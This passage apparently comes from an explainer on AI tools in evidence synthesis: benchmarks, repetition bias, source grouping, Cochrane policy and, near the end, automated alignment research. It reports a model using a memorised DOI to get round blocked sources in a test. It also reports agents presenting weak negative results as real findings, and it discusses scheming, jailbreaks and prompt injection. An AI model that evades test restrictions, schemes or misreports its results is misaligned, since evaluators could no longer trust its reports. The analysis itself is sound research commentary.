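| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
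| Claude (web) | 7 | Not tested |

Before the login, the five tools together found 57 articles, and each found between 4 and 12 of the 18 important ones. They found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Limited access explains much of this. Some sites blocked the tools from even free articles, and one publisher offers its older articles only as scanned images, which a text search can't read. Gemini may have done better than the table shows, because it reported 35 articles but named only 16.

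In the next experiment, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents, each received all 102 articles and wrote a synthesis organised around ten themes. The prompt instructed them to give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions and to call something a consensus only if the articles demonstrated one. It also included the line "Do not convert repeated unsupported claims into established facts".

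The tools did not fully follow their explicit instructions to be careful. All three described agreement in the literature with more confidence than the articles justified. NotebookLM wrote of an "absolute consensus", and both expert reviewers objected to its wording. The theme may have encouraged this overconfidence, since it asked for "areas of agreement".

One synthesis also repeated an error from the literature. It described the plume as warm, moist air, as several of the articles do, but the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism defined the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Checking the citations would not have caught the error, because real articles made the same claim.

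The tools did better at giving the important articles more weight. If they had cited articles at random, 18% of those cited would have been among the 18 important ones. The actual shares were 48% for Codex, 39% for NotebookLM and 23% for Claude Code. Claude Code cited all 18, but only by citing 79 articles in total.

When asked to classify each article, however, the tools often counted passing mentions of the plume as in-depth discussions. All three correctly identified the 18 articles that discussed it in depth, but Codex added 66 that only mentioned it, NotebookLM added 65 and Claude Code added 34. Codex's total was therefore 84. A synthesis that relied on such a count would overstate how much had been written about the plume in depth.

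Two experts rated the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written which.

| Tool | Accuracy (expert A) | Accuracy (expert B) | Insight (expert A) | Insight (expert B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Both experts rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues point out that their prompt penalized unsupported statements without rewarding interpretation, which probably made the syntheses less insightful. The ratings can't establish which tool was best because the experts gave the same score only 24% of the time, expert A had led the original review, and each tool wrote only one synthesis.

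### The CESAR study

None of these tests measured what happens when experienced reviewers use AI and check its work. Cochrane's CESAR study is designed to test this. In a 2022 survey cited by Tahmasebi and colleagues, 89% of respondents who worked on reviews and guidelines had used an automation tool. The main barrier to using these tools was not knowing how well they worked.

*Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for comparing AI tools with traditional review methods. According to Cochrane, the comparison covers roughly 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The first two tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. CESAR uses the design of an adaptive platform trial, which in drug research compares several treatments with one shared control group and lets researchers add or drop treatments without starting again.

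The rules for dropping a tool depend partly on what users expect of it. According to slides by Gartlehner, the team sets a high target, a level of performance above what 75% of users expect. If even the upper end of a tool's confidence interval falls short of that target, the tool isn't promising enough to continue. A tool has clearly failed if its best estimate falls below a separate, lower boundary.

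Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026, but none seem to be public yet. The design is more realistic than a benchmark because the reviewers are doing real work with tools they could keep using. But 15 updates may be too few to detect rare, serious errors. Even if a tool changed no conclusions in any of the 15, the true rate of changed conclusions could be as high as 18%.

### An imperfect answer key

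Almost all of these tests treat a published review's conclusions as correct. If 10% of the reviews' conclusions are wrong, a model that is always right will score only 90%, and a model that repeats every error will score 100%. When a model and a review disagree, the score alone can't show which is right.

Reviews also go out of date. One MedEvidence question is whether closing a small hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than drugs do. The answer marked correct is "no difference", which comes from a 2015 review of three trials. Trial results published in 2017 showed that closure prevents strokes in some patients, so a model that gave better advice based on current knowledge would lose a point.

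MedEvidence includes only reviews with 12 or fewer references, all of them in PubMed with an abstract. This excludes reviews whose authors tracked down unpublished trials, so a model can do well on MedEvidence without having to deal with publication bias.

A fairer method is to have experts examine each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the model. This takes far longer than automatic scoring, but it can reveal errors in the review as well as in the model's answer.

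### Reviews that the model has already seen

The review may have been in the model's training data. The model could then give the right conclusion without weighing any evidence, and it would probably do worse on a new question.

In MedEvidence's memory test, all five models did much better with the studies than without them. This offers some reassurance that the models weren't just recalling the reviews, but seeing the studies could also help a model recall the review that cited them. Blocking web pages doesn't remove what a model remembers. In the clean-room test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled a review's DOI and used it to fetch the article from a database that the researchers had not blocked. They have since closed that route.

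Memorisation may also help models more with famous reviews. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions from Cochrane reviews rose from about 50% for the least-cited reviews to nearly 80% for the most-cited. The review's age didn't seem to explain this. The most likely reason is that widely cited findings appear more often in training data. High scores on well-known reviews may therefore be a poor guide to a model's accuracy on obscure questions.

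The cleanest solution is to use reviews published after the model's training. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) has 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews first published between July and October 2026. Agents must search for the evidence themselves, and they are graded on the certainty of the evidence and the treatment's harms as well as the conclusion. This would penalise a model that gets the direction of a treatment's effect right but is too confident in it. The benchmark has no published results yet, and its grading rules are still a first draft.

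### How good are the evaluations?

Studies of AI-assisted reviews have many of the weaknesses that reviewers look for in medical research. The most serious is that few measure uncertainty, which models handle worst in MedEvidence. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a systematic review of language-model evaluations in health care, which found that only 1.2% of the studies assessed uncertainty or calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Without that measure, a tool that reports that it is unsure scores no higher than one that guesses wrongly.

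The evaluations also cover different tasks, so their scores together don't show whether a whole review is sound. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) notes that MedEvidence leaves out article screening and structured data extraction. A tool could do well at each task separately and still fail at a whole review because an early mistake carries through to the end.

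Language models often do the grading, and their agreement with experts depends on how clear the task is. In Jung and colleagues' study, two experts judging whether a review supported an agent's statements agreed with a kappa of only 0.52. The grading model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, so it is an acceptable substitute for one expert. At that level of agreement, however, small differences between systems may not be meaningful.

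MedEvidence has 284 questions, but the published accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 250, not 284, so the scores probably cover only 250 of the questions. This makes little difference to the findings, but anyone repeating the test would need to know which questions to use.

Counting favourable evaluations would not solve these problems. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite one such vote count, from a review of 37 studies of language models in systematic reviews. The studies' authors called the models promising in 54% of the studies, neutral in 24% and not promising in 22%.

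## How can a tool be made to weight quality over volume?

Developers can change which documents reach the model, how the model uses them, or which parts of the synthesis it does. Leaving the averaging to a statistical program protects best against weighting by volume. Once someone links a paper to a study already in the analysis, that paper adds no weight. Prompts and retraining can weaken repetition bias, but they don't reliably remove it.

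### Grouping papers by origin

A tool can group the papers it finds by the data they share and give the model one combined entry per group. In the supplement example, the model would then read three cohort entries and three trial entries instead of twelve papers.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested what happens when a tool groups evidence into records incorrectly. The researchers gave four small open-weight models excerpts for and against the answers to 204 yes/no questions. To imitate a wrong split, they took 160 words from one document and presented them as four records instead of one. To imitate a wrong merge, they took 40 words from each of four sources and presented them as one record instead of four. The words and their order stayed the same.

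Splitting one source raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging four sources lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

Four records also need more headers and labels than one, which may have made them more prominent. When the researchers gave both versions the same layout and length, the effects kept their direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. Differences in layout and length therefore probably explain much of the original effect.

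The researchers then wrote texts about 48 pairs of fictional products, again with matched layouts. Some sets of four texts restated a single marketing brief in different genres. Other sets drew on four independent sources, such as a laboratory test and service records. The table shows the results of both experiments in percentage points. The first two columns of results give one figure for each of two sets of questions, and a negative number means the effect went the other way.

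| Model | Gained by splitting one document | Lost by merging four sources | Gained by splitting one marketing brief | Lost by merging four product sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.4 and 25.2 | 25.2 and 24.7 | 18.5 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.6 and 24.4 | 31.8 and 31.6 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.5 and 10.3 | 9.1 and 10.1 | 27.4 | 15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 and 25.2 | 31.2 and 26.7 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

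Grouping had the opposite of the intended effect in two of the eight product results, so developers need to test it on the model they plan to use. All four models tested are far behind the leaders of late 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed repeated reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated how the reports depended on each other. Accurate groups are one way to give a model that information.

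A tool that groups papers can still use evidence from more than one paper in each group. When Liu, Zhou and Wang expanded a record from 40 to 160 words using text from the same document, its influence rose by 3 to 30 points because it contained more evidence. They recommend deleting exact copies within a group, keeping whatever the other papers add, and limiting the group's total contribution.

How papers should be grouped also depends on the claim. Suppose a paper repeats Cohort A's symptom results and adds blood tests from a new group of patients. The paper belongs with Cohort A for claims about symptoms but counts as an independent source for claims about blood tests. A tool that assigns each paper to one group for all claims will get one of the two wrong.

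If a tool adds up the groups' contributions explicitly, it can work out whether a suspected grouping error could reverse the answer. Suppose each group adds or subtracts at most one point, and the total is 4 points in favour of a treatment. Liu, Zhou and Wang prove that the total can't shift by more than the number of groups that disappear plus the number that appear. Wrongly merging two groups removes two and creates one, so it shifts the total by at most 3 points, and the total still favours the treatment. Two such mistakes could shift it by up to 6 points, enough to reverse the answer. The bound applies only to the calculated total, not to how a language model responds to the groups.

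### Detecting a shared origin

Two short papers might both describe 200 patients at a city clinic, of whom 40% improved. They could be two reports of one study, or two teams might have used the same template and found the same result. If the wording is identical in both situations, a program that reads only the text must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. However well it reads, the program needs information from outside the text, such as a trial registration number or a reply from the researchers, to tell the two situations apart.

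In less extreme cases, the text does contain clues, but finding them depends on how the texts are compared. In the product experiment, programs that searched for identical or overlapping wording missed every set of texts based on one marketing brief, while a program that compared meanings found them all. Liu, Zhou and Wang treat this only as a basic check, because they had built the texts from structured templates. Comparing meanings could easily fail on real research, where independent trials of one drug often describe very similar patients, methods and results.

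Shared mistakes are a better sign of copying than shared conclusions. Accurate sources often agree because they are both right, but independent sources are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) used this idea in *Integrating Conflicting Data* to detect copying between databases.

Suppose each source gets 80% of its entries right, and a wrong entry is equally likely to take any of ten values. Two independent sources are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of entries and share a wrong value on 10 × 0.02² = 0.4%. Now suppose one source copies 80% of its entries from the other and fills in the rest independently.

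| Entry the sources agree on | If independent | If one copies 80% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right value | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Same wrong value | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |

A shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct entry. Dong and colleagues' method repeatedly estimates in turn which values are true, how accurate each source is and which sources copy from others, and it gives less weight to votes that a source probably copied.

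The same reasoning applies to two papers with the same impossible percentage or misprinted sample size. But it assumes that independent studies make different errors, and they often make similar ones. Copy detection would rightly treat the three supplement cohorts as separate, but reviewers would still have to account for the cohorts' shared confounding.

*Counting copies as evidence*, a 2026 position paper by Rahadi, applies similar ideas to retrieval-augmented generation. According to Liu, Zhou and Wang, Rahadi proposes estimating a provenance graph, a map of which documents derive from others. A tool would use the map to calculate the effective number of independent sources, measure how much copies inflate its confidence, and discount clusters of copies when it combines answers.

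*GraphRAGProv* (2026) describes a system for an earlier step, recording where each statement came from. A language model turns passages into simple statements, such as a person's nationality, and links each one to its source passage, so the system can trace an answer back to its evidence. When two passages contain the same statement, each occurrence keeps its own identifier. This preserves the information a grouping program needs, but the system doesn't group the occurrences, so the nine cohort papers could still appear as nine separate occurrences of "the supplement reduces symptoms".

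Sorting papers into groups also requires a rule for partial overlap. *How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?* (2026), a study of sentence structure, applies such a rule to collections of text. It links two collections if at least 5% of the sentences in the smaller one also appear in the other, or if their sentence identifiers and sizes nearly match. All collections joined by a chain of links form one group, and the largest collection represents it. The researchers set aside pairs with 1% to 10% overlap to inspect by hand. They describe the procedure as a screen and "not proof" of independence, since different texts can still share a period or a set of annotation rules.

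A tool could do the same with papers by linking those that share participants. Chains of links would need careful checking. If one paper pools data from all three supplement cohorts, it links to every cohort paper, and the tool would merge three independent sources into one.

### Credibility scores and weighted retrieval

Grouping removes repetition but gives a well-run trial the same weight as a badly confounded cohort study. A tool can try to correct this by scoring each document's credibility.

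In *CrAM* (2024), Deng, Wang and colleagues used such scores to adjust a model's attention, the mechanism that controls how strongly each part of the input influences the next word. Documents with low scores had less influence on the answer. When the input included misinformation, the method improved question answering by more than 20% in three open-weight models.

This shows that scores can change how a model uses its documents, but the task was easier than judging research. The bad passages gave false answers to factual questions, whereas a confounded cohort study may report its data accurately and still be flawed, because confounding limits what the data can establish. The method also depends on the person or system that supplies the scores.

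A tool can also estimate reliability from the sources themselves. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, did this by comparing sources' answers to a set of questions without being told which answers were right. Their system then retrieves documents from the more reliable sources and combines the answers by a weighted vote.

A tool that estimates reliability from agreement can end up favouring volume again. Suppose it applied this method to the twelve supplement papers alone. The nine cohort papers are the majority, so they would get high scores, and the three trials would get low ones. The next weighted vote would favour the supplement by even more than 9 to 3. Comparing answers over many questions reduces the problem if sources make unrelated errors, but not if a whole field shares the same bias.

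Scores based on journals, institutions or citations have a similar flaw, because they reward prestige instead of sound methods. Models already tend to favour prestigious sources, so such scores would reinforce that preference.

A more useful label would describe what the researchers did, such as "patients knew which treatment they received". Like a RoB 2 judgement, it should apply to one result rather than the whole trial. Such labels take more work to produce than a journal ranking, and models make many mistakes when they assess risk of bias. But a reader can check a stated reason against the paper, which isn't possible with a credibility score of 7 out of 10.

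### Extraction, calculation and judgement

A language model can extract the data, a statistical program can average the results, and reviewers can rate the certainty of the evidence with GRADE. The model then doesn't have to decide how much each study counts.

| Step | What the model or software does | What a human checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Model suggests wording for the protocol | The question, outcomes, inclusion rules and smallest worthwhile effect |
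| 2. Search | Software runs the database search, and an AI tool looks for missed studies | The search terms and the coverage of registries and unpublished work |
| 3. Screen | Model acts as a second reviewer | Every disagreement, and a sample of the papers that both rejected |
| 4. Group | Software matches registration numbers, sites and dates, and the model suggests further links | Every proposed group, and any large study that stands alone |
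| 5. Extract | Model copies each number along with the passage or table it came from | Every number that will enter the average |
| 6. Assess bias | Model finds relevant passages and proposes answers to the signalling questions | Every answer, and the final judgement for each result |
| 7. Pool | Statistical program calculates the average and the interval | Which studies belong together, and how the result changes without the weaker ones |
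| 8. Rate certainty | Software displays the results and the bias judgements | Each GRADE decision, with a written reason |
| 9. Write | Model drafts a summary from the finished results table | Whether words such as "probably" and "may" match the ratings |

In the supplement example, step 4 reduces twelve papers to six studies, and step 7 pools only the three trials. If the Cohort A team publishes ten more papers on the same participants, the reviewers add them to Cohort A's entry and the average doesn't change. More cohorts with the same confounding wouldn't change it either, as long as the trials provide good enough evidence on their own.

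Volume can still affect the result before a statistical program calculates the average. A search that misses an unpublished trial or a grouping error that counts one trial twice will distort the average, and the program cannot detect either problem.

The numbers a tool extracts need close checking because one error can dominate the result. Bianchi (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model Elicit and Human*, compared Elicit's extractions from 20 studies with a human reviewer's. For treatment effects, 95% of the extractions only partly matched the reviewer's, mostly because they were less detailed. A meta-analysis can't use a partly correct effect, though Elicit has changed its models since the study.

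A program could check each study's weight against its number of participants and flag any weight that is far out of proportion. This would often reveal a standard error entered as a standard deviation. The program could also recalculate percentages from the reported counts.

Reviewers might judge bias better if they answered the questions themselves before seeing the model's answers. The clinicians who checked TRoB-1 saw its rating and explanation first and corrected fewer than half of its errors. This order would save less time but give the review two independent opinions.

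A statistical program should do the calculation, even though the strongest models can now handle the arithmetic, because anyone can rerun the program, get the same result and see each study's weight. A model that reads twelve papers and writes "the evidence suggests a modest benefit" leaves no calculation to rerun and no record of how much each study counted.

Human checks reduce the time saved. Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from 'weeks to hours'* (2026) reports on a paper from Oxford and Imperial College London that estimated a possible speed-up of nearly 20 times but still called for human oversight. A team short of time could limit the full procedure to the few outcomes that will affect a decision.

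### The current rules for published reviews

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) is the joint policy of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which between them publish systematic reviews on health, social policy and the environment. It allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Authors remain responsible for the result and must keep the AI under human oversight.

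Authors must also declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. This covers selecting studies, extracting data, assessing bias, combining results, rating certainty and drafting text about the strength of the evidence. They should name the tool, its version and the date of use, explain why it is suitable, and disclose any financial interest in it. They generally don't have to declare AI help with spelling or grammar.

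Flemyng and colleagues see a potential benefit in AI as well as risks. They suggest that an AI second reviewer could reduce the chance of wrongly excluding a relevant study, which is an estimated 13% when one person screens abstracts alone.

The policy supports RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), guidance for reviewers, developers and publishers. According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, RAISE began as one paper in September 2024 and is now a collection of three. The 2026 edition sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces on its website. Several examples below come from *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, in which the software company Nested Knowledge gives its own interpretation of the guidance.

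| Category | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Reviewers may use the output directly if they account for its limitations | Search agents for a first look at a literature |
| Human verification required | Reviewers must check the output, usually all of it | Drafting a protocol |
| Requires validation within the review | Reviewers may use the output if the tool performs well enough in a test on that review | Screening and data extraction |
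| Exploratory and supplementary use | Reviewers may use the output as a starting point or an addition to normal methods | AI-generated search strategies |
| Not acceptable for use | Reviewers should not rely on the output | Having a language model combine numerical results across studies |

The last example supports leaving the averaging to a statistical program, which Nested Knowledge places in the "acceptable" category. The company sells such a program, so readers should check its summary against the original guidance before relying on it. Thomas and Hair make a related point in one of their slides, "Summarisation is not synthesis". Nested Knowledge explains that synthesis, unlike summarisation, requires considering whether the studies can validly be combined and testing how robust the analysis is.

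The categories apply to tasks as well as tools. In its table, Cochrane accepts Undermind, Elicit and Asta for exploring a literature but adds that such agents "should not be used as part of any formal evidence retrieval". Asking one of them for a finished answer goes far beyond the use Cochrane accepts.

In *Right tool, right job*, a 2026 post on Cochrane's website, Flemyng says that the current recommendation for all tools based on language models is to "proceed with mitigations". Reviewers can either verify the output by reading and correcting it, or validate the tool by measuring its performance on part of the review before using it on the rest. Reasons to reject a tool include a lack of published validation in a relevant setting and performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies.

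There is no agreed standard for how well a tool must perform. Cochrane's CESAR study has set its own limits. It will drop a tool that catches fewer than 80% of eligible studies in screening, captures fewer than 92% of data items in extraction, or makes major errors in more than 3% of items. A tool must also still have a chance of reaching stricter targets of 95% for screening, 97% for extraction and 2% for major errors.

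A 2% rate of major errors would still mean four in a review with 200 extracted numbers. Neither the joint statement nor CESAR's limits include a test of whether repeated papers affect a tool's conclusions.

### Two tests a user can run

Users can test this with any tool that accepts uploaded documents. A fixed set of papers works better than a live search, whose results may change between attempts. In both tests, the user starts a new conversation each time and asks for a conclusion and a GRADE-style rating from high to very low.

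Adding copies of a paper should not change the tool's conclusion or rating. To test this, the user uploads a few papers that disagree and records the answer, then adds three copies of one paper on the weaker side and asks again.

A test that uses exact copies is too easy, since ordinary software can delete identical files. Reworded copies make a harder test, and Naphade found that paraphrases of one document changed models' answers more often than different documents did. The reworded copies should keep some sign of their origin, such as the cohort's name, recruitment dates or registration number, because without one even a careful expert might mistake them for new studies.

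The order of the papers can matter more than the copies. In one of Liu, Zhou and Wang's product tests with Qwen3-8B, merging four sources lowered their influence by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the reverse order. The user should therefore shuffle the papers and repeat both versions several times. Ten attempts without a changed conclusion are encouraging, but the conclusion could still change in as many as 26% of attempts.

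A tool could also pass by ignoring all new evidence. To rule this out, the user can replace the copies with a large, sound and independent study that contradicts the first answer. The conclusion or the rating should then change.

**A flawed method should lower the stated certainty.** The user replaces a sound method in one trial's report with a flawed one and leaves the results unchanged. For example, "sealed, opaque, numbered envelopes" could become "a list on the clinic wall", which would let staff see each patient's treatment in advance. The tool should then lower its rating and mention the flaw in its explanation.

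The edited trial has to matter to the conclusion. If it has only 5% of the weight in an average, a reviewer using GRADE might reasonably leave the rating unchanged. A set with one dominant trial works best, and the first rating must be above "very low" so that it can fall. The user should also edit the abstract and any other passage that describes the old method.

The test should not ask about the flaw directly, because models can often identify unreliable evidence when asked and then fail to use that knowledge in their answers. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found in *From Evidence to Belief* that models did not consistently adjust their confidence as the rules of probability require when the evidence varied in reliability. The models they tested are older than today's leading models, which is another reason to run the test on the tool actually in use.

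To check whether prestige affects the rating, the user can restore the sound method and change only the journal and the university. The rating should stay the same. Obscure or invented papers are best for all of these checks, because a model may remember a famous trial's real methods. Users should label the edited files clearly and delete them afterwards, so that an altered trial doesn't end up in a real review.

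## What happens when AI agents review the alignment literature?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Researchers look for failures such as deception, retrain models to remove them, and check whether the fix holds in new situations. Some people want AI agents to do much of this work because AI is also speeding up the development of more capable AI. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes two competing feedback loops, in which safety work must outpace or restrain the growth in capabilities at every stage.

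An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes and tests alignment methods. If it surveys the literature first, it can inherit the literature's emphasis on popular methods. Unlike a tool that only writes reviews, it can also discover by experiment that a popular method doesn't work, but only where an experiment can measure what matters.

### A survey of recipes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix. The failures included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open-weight model. Each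 attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and each team could work for up to 48 hours.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's result on a benchmark is how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closes, so an improvement from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these results, so a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

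Before the experiments began, four "librarian" agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a shared survey. One covered general safety training, one covered methods for the particular failure, one covered its causes and measurement, and one covered recent related work. They wrote an entry for each method with these fields:

- what the method is called and what type it is
- which problem it addresses and how
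- why it should work, and in which situations
- what the training rewards or penalises, with the main design decisions
- step-by-step instructions, including the settings for repeating it

None of these fields records how strong the evidence is. An agent reading them couldn't tell whether a recipe had worked once on a small model or many times in independent laboratories. The survey did include some criticism, since the librarian responsible for measurement also looked for pitfalls in the usual metrics.

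Chen and colleagues print an abridged entry that one of the researcher agents added during the sycophancy run. In it, the agent cites two preprints and a piece from the company Thinking Machines Lab, and calls the technique a "cheap, literature-supported way" to protect a model's general abilities. The abridged version doesn't mention how large the supporting experiments were or whether anyone had repeated them.

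The agents did well by the study's own measures. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. However, each researcher submitted a written idea and could not test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

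### Why the agents converged

For each failure, the agents mostly proposed one kind of method. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used self-distillation, which trains a model on its own answers from a setting where it behaves better. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature.

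That explanation is plausible but untested, because no run changed which papers the survey contained. The agents also saw each other's results on a shared leaderboard and could copy whatever was winning. They all ran on the same model, which had probably learned about the same popular methods in training. The short time limit discouraged slower approaches such as reinforcement learning.

The popular method, self-distillation, may also have been the best one available. In separate sycophancy runs, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The best score was 6.0% with public data and 4.5% when the agents could build their own data. Allowing a form of self-distillation raised the best score to 18.7%, and removing all the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap between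 6.0% and 18.7% is large.

An experienced human researcher also proposed much the same way to reduce deception as the agents did. Both suggested training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave to a neutral question, and their proposals cited two of the same papers. The researcher and the agents could have followed the same literature or recognised the same good idea.

Agents that started from different ideas still converged on similar proposals. In one experiment on jailbreaks, some teams received five different human ideas, one for each agent, some shared a single idea, and others received none. Chen and colleagues sorted the proposals into eight families and measured their variety by entropy, which is 0 bits if every proposal belongs to one family and 3 bits if all eight are equally common. The teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally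 common families, and the teams with one idea began at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. This difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the runs, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

The literature may have determined which method the agents started with, but they changed course when their results favoured another. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, once preference optimisation had started to score better.

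Forcing the agents to be original had mixed results. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal it rated 60 or lower out of 100 for surprise. The winning methods were more novel than before, and they beat the ordinary run's score on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. Chen and colleagues then tested them with Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents difficult conversations for another. The novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking, but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

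### How much did the survey matter?

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with some parts of the setup removed to find out which parts helped. The table gives the best score among the first 150 scored methods in each run.

| Literature survey | Internet access | Shared results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |

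Among the runs without internet access, the score was 29.4% with the survey and 20.7% without it. But agents with both the survey and internet access scored 23.3%, lower than those with the survey alone, even though they had access to more literature. Each condition had a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the gaps in the table. The survey may be useful, but this experiment can't establish that.

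The experiment also doesn't show whether a survey that rated its evidence would work better. For a task like this, ratings might mainly save time, because an agent that tries an overrated recipe gets a poor score half an hour later and can move on.

That correction covers only what the score measures. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second. The team could not have known this from its own results.

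Agents do worse when a task has no fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had engaged only shallowly with the literature, rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as real findings.

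The reviewers may have preferred their own approach, and they knew that agents had written the papers. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar problems, but both models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. If papers like these entered the literature, a later survey might report that an idea had failed when nobody had tested it properly.

### When experiments can't correct the mistake

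Some plans for automated alignment have each generation of AI help to align the next. In an early version of this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 build training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had already received some alignment-related training. After training on Sonnet's data, it scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

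*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the plan they examine, agents and human researchers together produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

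Researchers can't directly measure whether a new agent would cause serious harm without giving it a chance to do so. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can infer about the new agent from each result and combine all the results into one estimate. Bowkis and colleagues call these judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they lack clear criteria for success and that humans evaluate them in systematically flawed ways.

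Other sciences have survived bad judgement because later experiments exposed it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. If an alignment assessment is too optimistic, however, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely try something and learn from the outcome.

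This is consistent with the results from Chen and colleagues, who deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks can measure. Their agents could abandon a method when it scored badly, whereas an agent estimating whether its successor will deceive people after release gets no such score.

Combining the evidence is especially difficult because papers can share errors. Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of shared error:

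- the agents, which may have the same weights, training data and training process
- the human reviewers, who may have the same biases
- the research itself, which may rely on the same assumptions and methods

An assessment can therefore be wrong even if every paper in it is correct within its stated uncertainty. The links between papers can also change suddenly. For example, if many papers assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, all their conclusions become unreliable at once when a new model learns to do that.

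People make correlated mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Agents can write far more papers than people can check.

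### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose the odds that the agent is safe start at 1 to 1, and each paper doubles them. If the papers are independent, the odds after ten papers are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. The probability that the agent is unsafe is then 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

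Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has an 80% chance of being true. If it is true, the papers are as informative as before. If it is false, they say nothing, and the risk stays at 50%. None of the papers tests the assumption, so its chance of being true remains fixed at 80%. The risk is then

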